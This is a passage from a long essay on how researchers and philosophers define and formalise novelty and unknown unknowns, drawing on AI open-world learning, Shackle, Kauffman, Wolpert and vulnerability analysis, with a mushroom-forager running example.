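The forager had to choose a way of sorting mushrooms before she could count new kinds, and a neighbour who sorted them differently would get a different count. Some computer scientists build this dependence into the definition of novelty. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) call novelty "an agent-specific concept", because an object can be new to one agent and familiar to another. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. A guest counts as new if he looks different enough from every guest the robot already knows, so nobody has to list future guests in advance. He stops being new once the robot has learned to recognise him.

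### What the world contains and what an agent notices

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues generalise this idea in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021). They represent the state of the world as a list of numbers, *w*, which the agent can never inspect directly. A "perceptual operator" (the agent's senses or instruments) turns *w* into a usually shorter list of observations. The agent uses these observations to update its internal state and choose an action. Its experience *E* consists of all the world states it has been through, whether or not it remembers them.

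To decide whether a state *w*′ is new, one needs a function *D* that measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and a threshold δ for differences too small to matter. Then *w*′ is a world novelty if

min *D*(*w*, *w*′) > δ, where *w* ranges over *E*

In words, even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from *w*′ by more than the threshold. An observation novelty is defined by the same test, except that *D* compares only what the agent can observe. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent itself fails to match with anything it knows.

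Something can be new in the world without being new in what the agent observes. Suppose the world state for a mushroom consists of the cap's width and thickness in centimetres and its poison in milligrams. The forager has eaten mushrooms with the values (8, 2, 0) and (5, 1, 0), and now finds one with (8, 2, 50). If *D* is ordinary distance and δ is 1, the new mushroom is a world novelty, since it is 50 away from the nearest old one. But she observes only width and thickness, and in those it matches a mushroom she has eaten. Boult and colleagues call this an imperceptible novelty. They also allow for faux novelty, where something familiar merely looks new.

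If she had measured the poison in grams, the new mushroom would have been only 0.05 away from the old one and would not have counted as new. Boult and colleagues warn that plain distance depends on the choice of units and ignores how much each variable matters to the task. They therefore let *D* vary with the task, but someone still has to choose it. They also say that, in general, only an oracle with access to the true state of the world could determine that a world state is new.

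### New but harmless

Boult and colleagues apply the framework to CartPole, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. The agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole, the force of each push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

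To compare two versions of this world, Boult and colleagues start both from the same observations, apply the same push and take the squared difference between the next observations. They average this over the positions that arise. A different pushing force therefore counts as a novelty, but a different starting angle doesn't.

They then tested an agent that looks one step ahead. Before each push, it calculates where a push to the left or right would leave the pole, and chooses the better one. It uses the original values for gravity and the other hidden variables even when these have changed. Moderate changes in gravity, pole length or pushing force made its calculations wrong, but it balanced the pole just as well. It failed only at the extremes, for instance when a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it tipped the pole out of range at once. A sideways force on the cart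 reduced its performance more, and stronger forces reduced it further.

A sideways force can change which way the agent should push, whereas stronger gravity makes the pole fall faster but a pole that leans left still needs the cart to move left. Boult and colleagues measure the harm by regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. They call a novelty "managed" if the regret is minimal. So something very dissimilar to what the agent has seen before may be harmless, while the poisonous mushroom, which the forager can't tell from a familiar kind, may kill her.

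Regret is not quite a measure of danger either, because it is zero when even the best action fails. If the sideways force exceeds the pushing force, for example, the pole falls whatever the agent does. A drought that killed every mushroom in the wood would cause the forager no regret in this sense, although she would starve. Regret also cannot serve as a warning, because nobody can calculate it until the unknown thing has become known.

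### Judging new cases and generating them

The test above applies to a situation that has already arisen. Other researchers define novelty by the changes that produce it. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes an environment by its space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change them and the constraints on what can happen, and defines a novelty as a transformation of one of these. In his example, an underwater vehicle designed for coastal waters approaches a volcanic vent, where it meets unfamiliar upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

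Langley gives only an outline. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, provide a formal language in which a program can alter either an environment's dynamics or the process that sets up its scenarios. They say it supplies infinitely many novelties without experts designing each one. They also object to agent-relative definitions, because under these two agents can't face the "same" novelty unless their past experience is identical. If the neighbour has lived through a blight and the forager hasn't, a new blight is novel only to the forager. Molineaux and colleagues would define the novelty as a difference between two woods, which would let us compare how both women cope with it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the definition no longer shows for whom the blight was an unknown unknown.

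Boult and colleagues argue that any generative theory must be incomplete. Spelled out, their argument is roughly this:

1. A generative theory starts from defined worlds and a set of transformations that one could write out as a list, even if the list never ends.
2. Everything the theory can produce follows from these.
3. Its products therefore form a closed world.
4. The real world is open, so it contains novelties that the theory cannot produce.

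The last step needs support showing that a generative theory leaves something out, because a closed system can be complete. For example, starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1 produces every whole number. If the world state consists of real numbers, the theory does leave something out, since no list contains every possible strength of gravity. But a list that rises in small enough steps comes within the threshold δ of every strength in a given range, so these omissions don't matter by Boult and colleagues' own test.

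A missing variable matters more, but the test that judges novelty can lack that variable too. The test's world state has a fixed number of dimensions, and *D* compares states only on those. If poison is not one of them, the deadly mushroom counts as identical to the old one, and even an oracle using that *D* would miss it. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that the world may change in ways that break the oracle's assumptions as well as the agent's. One can add the missing dimension afterwards, but the same is true of a missing transformation in a generative theory.

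Judging observations does have an advantage over generating them when the observations are rich. A digital photograph is a list of brightness values, and a test on those values may flag an animal as unlike anything seen before, even if nobody had imagined such an animal. A program that generated every possible photograph would eventually produce one of the same animal, but it would not identify that photograph.

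### Types of change and new vocabulary

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on open-world novelty, SAIL-ON, which treated a situation as novel if it broke an assumption, stated or unstated, behind an agent's picture of the world. A working group in the programme sorted novel situations into eight levels. The table paraphrases the levels from *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) and *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), and adds examples from the forager's wood.

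| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will | A deadly new variety of mushroom |
| Agents | Beings with a will | Wild boar arrive |
| Actions | What other agents do | The boar learn to dig up mushrooms |
| Relations | Fixed relations between things | A deadly variety now grows among edible ones |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | A mushroom reacts with wine |
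| Environments | The general setting | The ground stays frozen until May |
| Goals | What other agents want | A neighbour starts gathering to sell |
| Events | Changes that no agent brings about deliberately | A blight kills the familiar varieties |

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* acknowledges that some novelties fit more than one level and that the hierarchy may not cover every novelty. Even so, a list of types can help someone who has no list of instances. A forager who reads "events" and asks what might happen to the whole wood could think of a blight, which would then be a known unknown.

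*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) defines a novelty as something missing from the sets of entities, predicates, states and operators that an agent knows at the start. A predicate is a property or relation, and an operator is an action with known conditions and effects. In the paper's example, an agent in a game like Minecraft has to make a pogo stick and knows how to get rubber from an ordinary tree with a tap. Then a rubber tree appears, and the agent can get rubber only by placing a tap in front of that tree. Its old plan fails at this step, so it has to learn a new sequence of actions by trial and error.

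### Staying surprising but learnable

So far novelty has been a property of single situations. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system that keeps producing it. The system makes a sequence of artefacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error about artefact *T* after seeing the first *t* artefacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

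- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). Whatever the observer has seen, harder artefacts are still to come.
- **Learnability:** if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more artefacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

A student who follows another laboratory's papers might find them open-ended in this sense. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the channel to an arbitrary new distribution, the pictures may stay novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

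Whether a process counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that someone who already knew the optimal strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and that an average player would eventually stop learning from it. They also note that open-endedness does not guarantee coverage. A process can keep producing surprises and still miss a strategy that defeats it. Other researchers found such strategies against reimplementations of AlphaZero, and these are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

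The definition also admits some very dull systems. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever, adding 1 to a running total for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The best forecast at toss *t* of the total at a later toss *T* is the current total, and its expected squared error is *T* − *t*, the number of tosses in between. This error grows as *T* rises and shrinks as *t* rises, so the running total meets both conditions even though it only ever produces another whole number.

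Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They define the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that earns that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. A choice among eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to specify any of them.

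Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes, which amounts to an endless row of switches that each change the reward by an unknown amount. Switches lower the reward by 1 on average, but about 16% raise it, so an agent can always earn more by finding more of the good ones. This excludes useless surprises such as the coin total, since watching the coin doesn't increase an agent's reward. But every discovery is the value of another switch, and Zhu and Van Roy could describe all the switches in one line before the agent had touched any.

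### What would make a novelty qualitative

A qualitative novelty is a change that needs a new concept or variable to describe it, not only a new value of an old variable, such as stronger gravity in CartPole. A distance measure alone can't identify a qualitative novelty, because it compares states only along dimensions that somebody has already chosen. Goel and colleagues' definition comes closer, but whether a rubber tree is a new entity or an old entity, "tree", with a new value for "species" depends on the vocabulary the agent started with. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) gives a similar case from Monopoly, where it is unclear whether a biased die belongs to a new class of objects. The die only has new values for a player who already thinks of dice as having adjustable odds, but a player who has never thought of dice as having odds needs a new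 concept to describe it.

Requiring that a new concept be impossible to define in the old vocabulary seems too strict for unknown unknowns. The forager had never conceived of a mushroom that reacts with wine, yet she already knew every word in that description. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a preprint on open-ended intelligence, relies on a condition of this kind, since it requires each new system of reasoning to introduce distinctions that nobody could derive from the previous one.

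A more promising criterion is how much a new concept shortens the description of what has happened. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, starts from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best hypothesis *H* for data *D* minimises *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. Alspector's own aim is to predict how hard a novelty is to adapt to, which he estimates from how much the agent has to edit a compressed version of its model. One of his examples illustrates the difference between quantitative and qualitative change. If new data points lie near an old curve, adjusting the curve's coefficients is enough, but if the old curve was a polynomial and the new points follow a sine wave, the shortest description may require a different family of functions.

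Suppose the forager has a record of 100 meals of one variety, including what she drank, and ten of them made her ill. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten meals out of 100, so it takes about 44 bits to specify which ten. If she fell ill after exactly the meals where she drank wine, the rule "it reacts with wine" can replace the list. If the rule takes 20 bits to state, the new concept saves 24 bits. With only three illnesses, the list would take about 17 bits and adding the concept would make the description longer, but with four the list would take about 22 bits and the concept would shorten the description slightly.

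This criterion doesn't require anyone to list the possible concepts beforehand, and it explains why a new concept can be valuable even when old words can define it. But nobody can compute the shortest description in general. Alspector suggests using ordinary compression programs as a substitute and acknowledges that the framework still needs theoretical justification and experimental tests. Description lengths also depend on the language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes them by at most a fixed amount, which matters little over thousands of meals but could easily exceed 24 bits.

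Description length can also be used to compare things without choosing dimensions. The information distance between two objects is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns a description of either into the other. *Few-Shot Non-Parametric Learning with Deep Latent Variable Model* (2022) restates a theorem that, up to a constant, this distance is no greater than any other admissible distance, which roughly means any meaningful distance that a program can compute. Objects that are close by any such measure are therefore also close by this one. But the programs work on existing descriptions. If the forager had not recorded what she drank, compressing her records could not have revealed the reaction with wine.

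The criterion also works only in hindsight. After three illnesses, the forager's shortest description still treats them as bad luck. A blight that comes once in her life may never justify a concept of its own, and a deadly variety would kill her before she had enough evidence to justify one.

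## The view that formalisation is impossible in principle

Until the forager thinks of a reaction with wine, she can't use that idea to shorten her record of illnesses. Some philosophers, economists and biologists think every formal treatment of unknown unknowns must fail because nobody can represent a possibility before conceiving of it. Their arguments start from different assumptions and rule out different things.

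### The wheel that nobody could forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper gave an influential version of the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will discover, because anyone who knew a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

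Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that the prediction has failed, because he has just invented the wheel himself. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King applied the same idea to probability in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, they write: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." The argument has three premises:

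1. To give an event a probability, a person must be able to identify the event.
2. To identify the invention of the wheel, she must have the concept of a wheel.
3. To have the concept of a wheel is to have invented it.
4. So nobody can give the invention of the wheel a probability before someone has invented it.

The third premise is true of few inventions. People had the concept of a flying machine for centuries before anyone built one that worked, and in 1900 they could reasonably disagree about the chance of one by 1910. MacIntyre limited his claim to innovations that consist essentially in working out a radically new concept. The second premise is also too strong in some cases, because a person can identify an invention by what it would do. A doctor can estimate the chance of a cure for a disease within 20 years without knowing how the cure would work.

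These replies don't help with another case. Lehman and colleagues ask what basis a caveman could have for estimating the year in which someone will invent the GPU, a type of computer chip. He lacks even the concept of a computer, so he can't describe the chip or what it would do.

He could still estimate how often new things appear. Suppose his tribe remembers four new kinds of tool in the last 200 years. If new tools arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is 1 − e^−0.5, or about 39%. This satisfies the first premise, because he can identify the event "a new kind of tool" without knowing what the tool will be. The wheel argument therefore rules out his assigning a probability to the invention of the wheel, but not to the arrival of some new invention.

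Popper's reasoning does apply to the assumption of a steady rate. Writing and printing presumably changed how quickly people invented other things, and nobody could have allowed for that change before conceiving of writing or printing. Even the urn model in which each novelty triggers others keeps the strength of this effect fixed. An unforeseen invention could therefore make an estimated rate wrong, which is a reason to distrust the estimate over long periods but not to abandon it. Popper said that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction.

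### Shackle's residual hypothesis

The English economist George Shackle objected to probability for a different reason. He was interested in decisions such as a large investment, which change the circumstances so much that nobody can repeat them and collect statistics. An investor can name some of the possible results, but she knows that her list is incomplete, so she has to add a "residual hypothesis" that covers everything else. Shackle's argument, in works such as *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961), was roughly this:

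1. The probabilities of rival hypotheses must add up to 1.
2. The probability of each hypothesis therefore depends on how much its rivals take.
3. One of the rivals is the residual hypothesis, and the investor can't judge how much it should take because she doesn't know what it contains.
4. So she has no basis for giving a probability to any hypothesis on her list.

The residual hypothesis is another name for the catch-all, and the best reply is the same as in the food inspector's case. The investor can still judge one named result to be twice as probable as another, however much probability is assigned to the residual. Shackle's conclusion therefore holds for the absolute probabilities of named results but not for the ratios between them.

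Shackle proposed replacing probability with "potential surprise", the degree of surprise that a person expects she would feel if a hypothesis turned out to be true. The scale runs from zero, for something she regards as perfectly possible, to a maximum for something she regards as impossible. Any number of rival hypotheses can have zero surprise at once. If *s*(*A*) is the surprise of *A*, then

*s*(*A* or *B*) = the smaller of *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*)

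and she believes *A* to the degree that she would be surprised by its opposite.

Suppose the forager uses a scale from 0 to 10. She gives 0 to the possibilities that a mushroom is tasty or bland, 4 to the possibility that it will make her ill and 9 to the possibility that it is deadly. If she then learns that some mushrooms are hallucinogenic, she can give that possibility a 3 without changing the other numbers, whereas with probabilities she had to lower the others to make room for it.

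But the residual hypothesis is a problem here too. Before she learns about hallucinogens, the strength of her belief that a mushroom is either tasty or bland equals how surprised she would be if it were neither. That is the smallest of 4, 9 and *r*, the number she gives the residual. If *r* is 0, because something she hasn't thought of is always perfectly possible, the strength of her belief is 0 as well. The same is true of any other claim that the residual would contradict, so she can't believe anything on her list to any degree. If *r* is above 0, she has to say how surprised she would be by things she can't describe, which is as hard as giving them a probability.

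Shackle distinguished a "counter-expected" event, which a person had considered and thought unlikely, from an "unexpected" one, which the person had never considered. If a roulette ball lands on 00, the result is counter-expected for a player who had wrongly ruled 00 out and unexpected for one who had never heard of it. Shackle's measure, potential surprise, covers only counter-expected events. It also gives no averages, so an airline can't use it to weigh the cost of spare fuel against the risk of running short.

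Shackle objected to probability, but the alternative he proposed, potential surprise, is also a formal system with exact rules. Later systems such as possibility theory have rules of a similar form.

### Uses that nobody can list

The next argument comes from biology. In physics, a phase space is the set of all states that a system can be in, such as every combination of position and momentum that a planet could have, and the laws of motion describe paths through this space. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution has no such space that anyone could state beforehand:

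1. To write a law of motion, one must first state the phase space.
2. In evolution, the variables that matter are the functions of an organism's parts and the niches in which organisms live.
3. The possible uses of a part are "indefinite and unorderable", so no procedure can list them.
4. So nobody can state the phase space of evolution in advance.
5. So no law determines how life will evolve.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, an organ containing air and water that lets a fish hover at a given depth. It developed from the lungs of early fish after water got into some of them. Biologists call a feature a preadaptation when it has no importance for one purpose but proves useful for another after circumstances change. The bones of the middle ear similarly developed from jawbones. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name all the preadaptations that might arise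 in humans alone over the next three million years, because nobody could name every environment in which a feature might prove useful, or know when the list was complete.

The swim bladder also illustrates what Kauffman calls the adjacent possible, meaning the things one step away from what exists now. Swim bladders became part of it once there were fish with lungs, and their evolution then added a worm or bacterium that lives only inside them. Longo and colleagues say that the swim bladder "enables" such a worm to evolve by creating a niche, but does not cause it to evolve. They conclude that, because each step creates new possibilities, we know neither what will happen nor what can happen.

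Part of the third premise concerns possibilities that are too numerous to work through but can still be fully defined. Longo and colleagues calculate that the universe would need 10³⁹ times its present lifetime to make every protein that is 200 amino acids long. These proteins are all the sequences formed by choosing one of 20 kinds of amino acid for each of 200 positions, which gives 20²⁰⁰ possibilities. But nobody has a similar set of basic elements from which to construct all possible uses.

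Kauffman often makes this point with a story about the first tractors. The engineers needed a massive engine, which broke every chassis they mounted it on, until one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli call such uses affordances, a term from psychology for what an object offers to an organism, and argue that set theory can't represent them. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) gives the central step of the argument. By the axiom of extensionality, two sets are equal if they have the same members. Since nobody can list all the uses of an engine block or a screwdriver, nobody can prove that the set of uses of one is identical to the set of uses of the other. The paper concludes that no mathematics based on set theory, which is nearly all of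 mathematics, can be used to deduce the future of life.

This step is weak because the axiom states what it is for two sets to be equal, and doesn't require anyone to list their members or prove that they match. Computer scientists prove theorems about the set of all programs that eventually stop, although no procedure can decide for every program whether it belongs to that set. In Kauffman's example, a single use is enough to show that the two sets differ, because an engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor and a screwdriver can't.

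A second step in the argument, as a reviewer of the 2021 paper summarised it, is that the axiom of choice implies that the members of any set can be put in an order with a first member, but uses have no natural order and no first. Here too, the axiom guarantees only that some order exists, not that it is natural or that anyone can write it down, and mathematicians can't write one down for the real numbers either.

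Kauffman and Roli narrowed their claim through their exchange with the reviewers, whose reviews the journal published. The first version of the paper, posted in January 2021, concluded that there can be no mathematical theory of affordances. The published version claims only that no theory based on sets can deduce how life will evolve. One reviewer suggested using category theory instead. Another asked whether the obstacle lies in our knowledge or in the world, since the positions and velocities of an organism's molecules might in principle provide a complete phase space. Kauffman and Roli answered that it lies in the world, because possibilities are themselves in the world. In 2025, Garte, Marshall and Kauffman restated the broader theme in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*, again arguing that set theory fails to capture the creativity of evolution.

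If Kauffman and Roli are right that there is no definite collection of uses for a set to contain, their conclusion is much harder to avoid. But the examples don't establish this. They show that nobody in the age of lungfish could have listed the uses of a lung, which would be equally true if the uses formed a definite collection that nobody could know. The reviewer's list of molecular arrangements also has a weakness, as Longo and colleagues would point out. It may well include every possible fish, but it doesn't mark which arrangements would count as organs for hovering. So even a complete list of physical states wouldn't give biologists the list of functions they need.

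Set theory can also represent affordances among things that someone has already described. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance as a set of triples of an actor, an object and an environment. Whether someone can dunk a basketball, for instance, depends on her height and agility, the size of the ball and whether the playground has a hoop. The paper also allows for descriptions that are too coarse. If two actors have the same recorded height and agility but only one can dunk, both count, on those records, as only "possibly" able to.

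This method can warn the forager that her records lack a property that matters. If one mushroom was deadly and another with the same width and thickness was harmless, the method classes both as "possibly deadly". She can then infer that a property is missing, but not which one. The warning comes only after someone has eaten the deadly mushroom, and Gruszczyński and colleagues assume that the recorded properties are correct. The logic does not predict new uses, so it doesn't contradict Kauffman and Roli's published claim, but it is a counterexample to the claim in their first version.

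One can also define the adjacent possible without listing what it contains. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines *P*ₜ as the set of things possible for a person at time *t*. The process is open-ended if *P*ₜ₊₁ contains something that *P*ₜ does not, and the adjacent possible is *P*ₜ₊₁. We can't use this definition to work out what *P*ₜ₊₁ contains, but it makes the idea precise enough to reason about.

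Longo and colleagues themselves describe cases in which physicists work with a phase space whose number of dimensions they can't fix in advance. In statistical mechanics, the space has 6*n* dimensions, where *n* is the number of particles and may vary at random. Physicists can treat *n* as another variable because any extra particles are of known kinds. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody can treat new dimensions of unknown kinds in a similar way.

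### What no predictor can predict

Popper also held that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a similar theorem about Laplace's demon, an intellect imagined by Pierre-Simon Laplace that knows everything about the present and can therefore calculate the whole future. Wolpert shows that no such intellect can exist inside the universe whose future it predicts.

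He starts with the set *U* of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A predicting device is part of the universe, so its setting and its answer, yes or no, both depend on which history *u* is the actual one. Let *Y*(*u*) be its answer, and let Γ(*u*) be the quantity it is supposed to predict. The device succeeds if, for every possible value *K*, it has a setting that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to *K*?" The simplest case in which it must fail is a question about the device itself:

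1. Let the quantity to predict be the device's own answer, so that Γ(*u*) = *Y*(*u*).
2. To succeed, the device needs a setting that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Will your answer be no?"
3. If it answers yes, its answer was not no, so it is wrong.
4. If it answers no, its answer was no, so it is wrong again.
5. So it has no such setting, and there is something it cannot predict.

The theorem still applies if one adds a second demon to predict whatever defeats the first, and an "overseer demon" to choose between them, because the three together form another device. Wolpert considers this case in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). The theorem also holds if the universe has only finitely many states, or if the device can compute things that no ordinary computer can.

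A related theorem shows that two devices can't both predict each other if their settings are independent. If they could, the first would have a setting that always gave the same answer as the second, and the second would have a setting that always gave the opposite answer to the first. Since the settings are independent, both could be in use at once, and the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

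These theorems are as secure as any in the subject, but the failure they describe doesn't come from missing concepts. The device in the proof has all the concepts it needs, including "yes" and "no", and fails because the question is about its own answer. The proof allows it to predict everything else without error. For example, whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on a forager's forecast, so the theorems are consistent with her always being right about mushrooms. The results matter more where a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, as when investors act on a prediction of share prices.

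Wolpert's theorems also depend on the kind of list that Longo and colleagues think impossible. Wolpert doesn't have to describe every history in *U*, but he assumes that they form a definite set, and he proves that even someone who had the whole set could not always predict correctly. This argument rules out only unerring prediction. He later extends the framework to devices that predict with some probability and proves limits on how well they can do so, but this doesn't prove that their predictions have no value.

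### The modeller's own blind spots

Only somebody who already knew about the reaction with wine could build the forager's lattice of state spaces. Similarly, Faulkner and colleagues sort the possible values of an unknown into a table, with one cell for values that are possible but that the person has not imagined. In the roulette example, they can put 00 in this cell because they have heard of American roulette. Their table covers only values that somebody in the group or community concerned could conceive of, so it would omit a pocket that nobody there had thought of.

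This suggests a general objection to formal models of ignorance:

1. A model of someone's ignorance states what she is missing.
2. Whoever writes the model has therefore conceived of it.
3. So the modeller's own unknown unknowns are not in the model.
4. The same is true of anyone who tries to model her own ignorance, so nobody can represent her own unknown unknowns.

This outside-standpoint objection is broader than the closed-world argument, which concerned only theories that generate novelties. The objection applies equally to a test of novelty, a table of cells or a lattice.

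One reply is that a model may describe ignorance without removing it. A physiologist can explain why every eye, including her own, has a blind spot, and can estimate its size. She still can't see what falls in her blind spot, but she has learned to turn her head before crossing a road. Similarly, a modeller can prove that anyone unaware of an event has certain other gaps in their knowledge, and accept that this is true of herself.

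The first premise is also false of many models. When Dekel and colleagues proved that a single state space leaves no room for unawareness, they used a letter, *E*, that could stand for any event, even one that no human being will ever conceive. The reaction with wine was only an illustration. The forager can also say of herself, "There is something I have not thought of", and Karni and Vierø's blank outcome *x* gives that claim a place in her decisions.

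The objection still limits how such models can be used. The forager can't learn from a general statement about *E* whether her own *E* is a blight or a deadly variety. To find out, she would have to ask someone who knows, or wait. The objection therefore succeeds against any model presented as containing its author's particular unknown unknowns, but not against models used only to make general claims about unknown unknowns.

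### Evolution without formulas

Lehman and colleagues raise the most sweeping possibility, though they do so tentatively. Their reasoning concerns robustness rather than representation:

1. Evolution has produced organisms that cope with unforeseen conditions much better than machine-learning systems do.
2. Evolution used no formalism.
3. So robustness to the unforeseen doesn't require a formalism.
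4. So robustness may lie "beyond precise formalization".

How far biology supports the first premise depends on how one interprets the record of which species survived and which died out. But even if the premise is true, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because a formula can describe a process that doesn't use one. Birds flew for well over a hundred million years without any theory of flight, and engineers now have one.

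An example that Lehman and colleagues use for another purpose illustrates this. Some cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years, and because these numbers are prime, predators with shorter cycles find it harder to exploit them. A predator that peaks every four years can coincide with every emergence of a 12-year cicada, but with a 13-year cicada only once in 52 years. So people can sometimes explain mathematically a solution that evolution reached blindly, but they do so with hindsight and for a danger they can name. A formula for coping with dangers that nobody can name would be harder to give, and Lehman and colleagues doubt that it is possible.

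They don't claim to have shown that formalisation is impossible. They call the idea conceivable, admit that it could seem unlikely, and invite other researchers to disprove it. They also suggest some partial formalisms, such as a precise account of what makes one situation qualitatively different from another. More practically, they argue that machine learning researchers tend to organise subfields around formal problem statements, so a problem that resists such a statement may get little attention even if it is important.

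Doing without a formalism also has a drawback. In a comment on an earlier proposal by Kauffman for a science less dependent on deduction, the mathematician Rosinger (2009) observed that the loose processes of biology produce individual creatures, not theories. He added that a failed creature carries practically no risk, whereas a mistaken theory may become part of further theories. The same difference matters for policies. Evolution can produce many ways of living and lose most of them, but a town that needs a flood plan can't try a thousand plans and keep those that work. It has to judge the plan beforehand, and some kind of formal measure would help.

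### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that unknown unknowns can't be formalised may mean that nobody can list every possibility, that nobody can predict a particular novelty, that nobody can give novelty a probability, or that no partial formalism is useful. The arguments support some of these claims much better than others.

| Argument | No complete list | No particular prediction | No probability | No useful partial formalism |
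|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel | Yes, if new concepts are still to come | Yes, where to describe the thing is to invent it | Only for that particular thing | No |
| Shackle's residual hypothesis | Takes this as a premise | No | For single hypotheses, but not for their ratios | No |
| Unlistable uses | Yes, for functions | Yes, for new functions | Not for how often they arise | No |
| Wolpert's theorems | No | Only that no device is right about everything | No | No |
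| The outside standpoint | Yes, for the modeller's own list | Yes, for the modeller's own blind spots | Only for those blind spots one by one | No |
| Evolution without formulas | No | No | No | Raises the possibility |

The first claim is true only of detailed lists. The list "war or no war" is complete, and so is the list of ways three mushrooms can match or differ. Nobody can write a list that is both complete and detailed enough to show what to do in each case, because some details need concepts that nobody has yet. This also settles most of the second claim, since nobody can specifically predict a novelty that nobody can describe.

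Schipper's partitions are a complete sample space for the question of when something new will appear, so probabilities can be assigned to that question even without a complete list of outcomes. This counters the common argument that the third claim follows from the first because, without such a list, there is no sample space and therefore no probabilities. How good the resulting probabilities are depends on the evidence, which is a separate matter from whether they are possible in principle.

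None of the six arguments establishes the fourth claim, and the cautious neighbour's policy is a small counterexample. Her rule of eating only familiar kinds is exact, and it covers every new variety she can tell from the old ones, even though she never listed the new ones.

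## Measuring a policy's exposure without forecasting the event

The neighbour's rule and the airline's spare fuel can protect against causes nobody has imagined, because many different causes act through a few effects, such as eating a poisonous mushroom or staying in the air longer than planned. If people can list those effects, they can measure how badly a policy performs under each one without forecasting what will cause it.

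### Working back from the harm

In vulnerability analysis, planners start by naming the outcomes they want to avoid, as Guillaume (2019) explains in *Blackboxing unknown unknowns through vulnerability analysis*. They then look for conditions that would lead to those outcomes, and manage the system to prevent the conditions or adapt to them. They can leave the causes of these conditions in a "black box", because they don't have to understand the causes before acting.

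Guillaume's example is a choice between storing water in a dam and storing it underground for use in dry years. Underground storage loses less water to evaporation, but planners who choose it would regret it if the dam proved better value. Suppose they expect underground storage to be worth $10 million more than the dam. The advantage disappears if the equipment costs $10 million more than expected, if the irrigated crops bring in $10 million less, or if each estimate is too optimistic by $5 million. The planners can calculate this without knowing whether a strike, a steel shortage or something unimagined would raise the cost. They can also watch the cost and respond if it rises. A fixed-price contract would protect them from the rise but expose them to a new risk that the contractor might not finish the job.

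Somebody still has to name the bad outcome. A reader of Guillaume's article raised the case of HIV-positive patients who fed their medicine to their animals, which the project's planners had not considered. Guillaume replied that the planners could have made "patients take their medicine" the objective and allowed for it to fail for unknown reasons. This would cover the harm to the patients, but not harm to the animals unless somebody had listed that as well.

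### Fragility as curvature

Vulnerability analysis shows how large a shock has to be to cause harm. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, examine how harm grows with the size of the shock. One large knock breaks a coffee cup that has survived thousands of small ones. If harm were proportional to the size of the shock, the small knocks would already have added up and broken the cup. Taleb and Douady conclude that for anything that has survived in use, harm must rise faster than the size of the shock.

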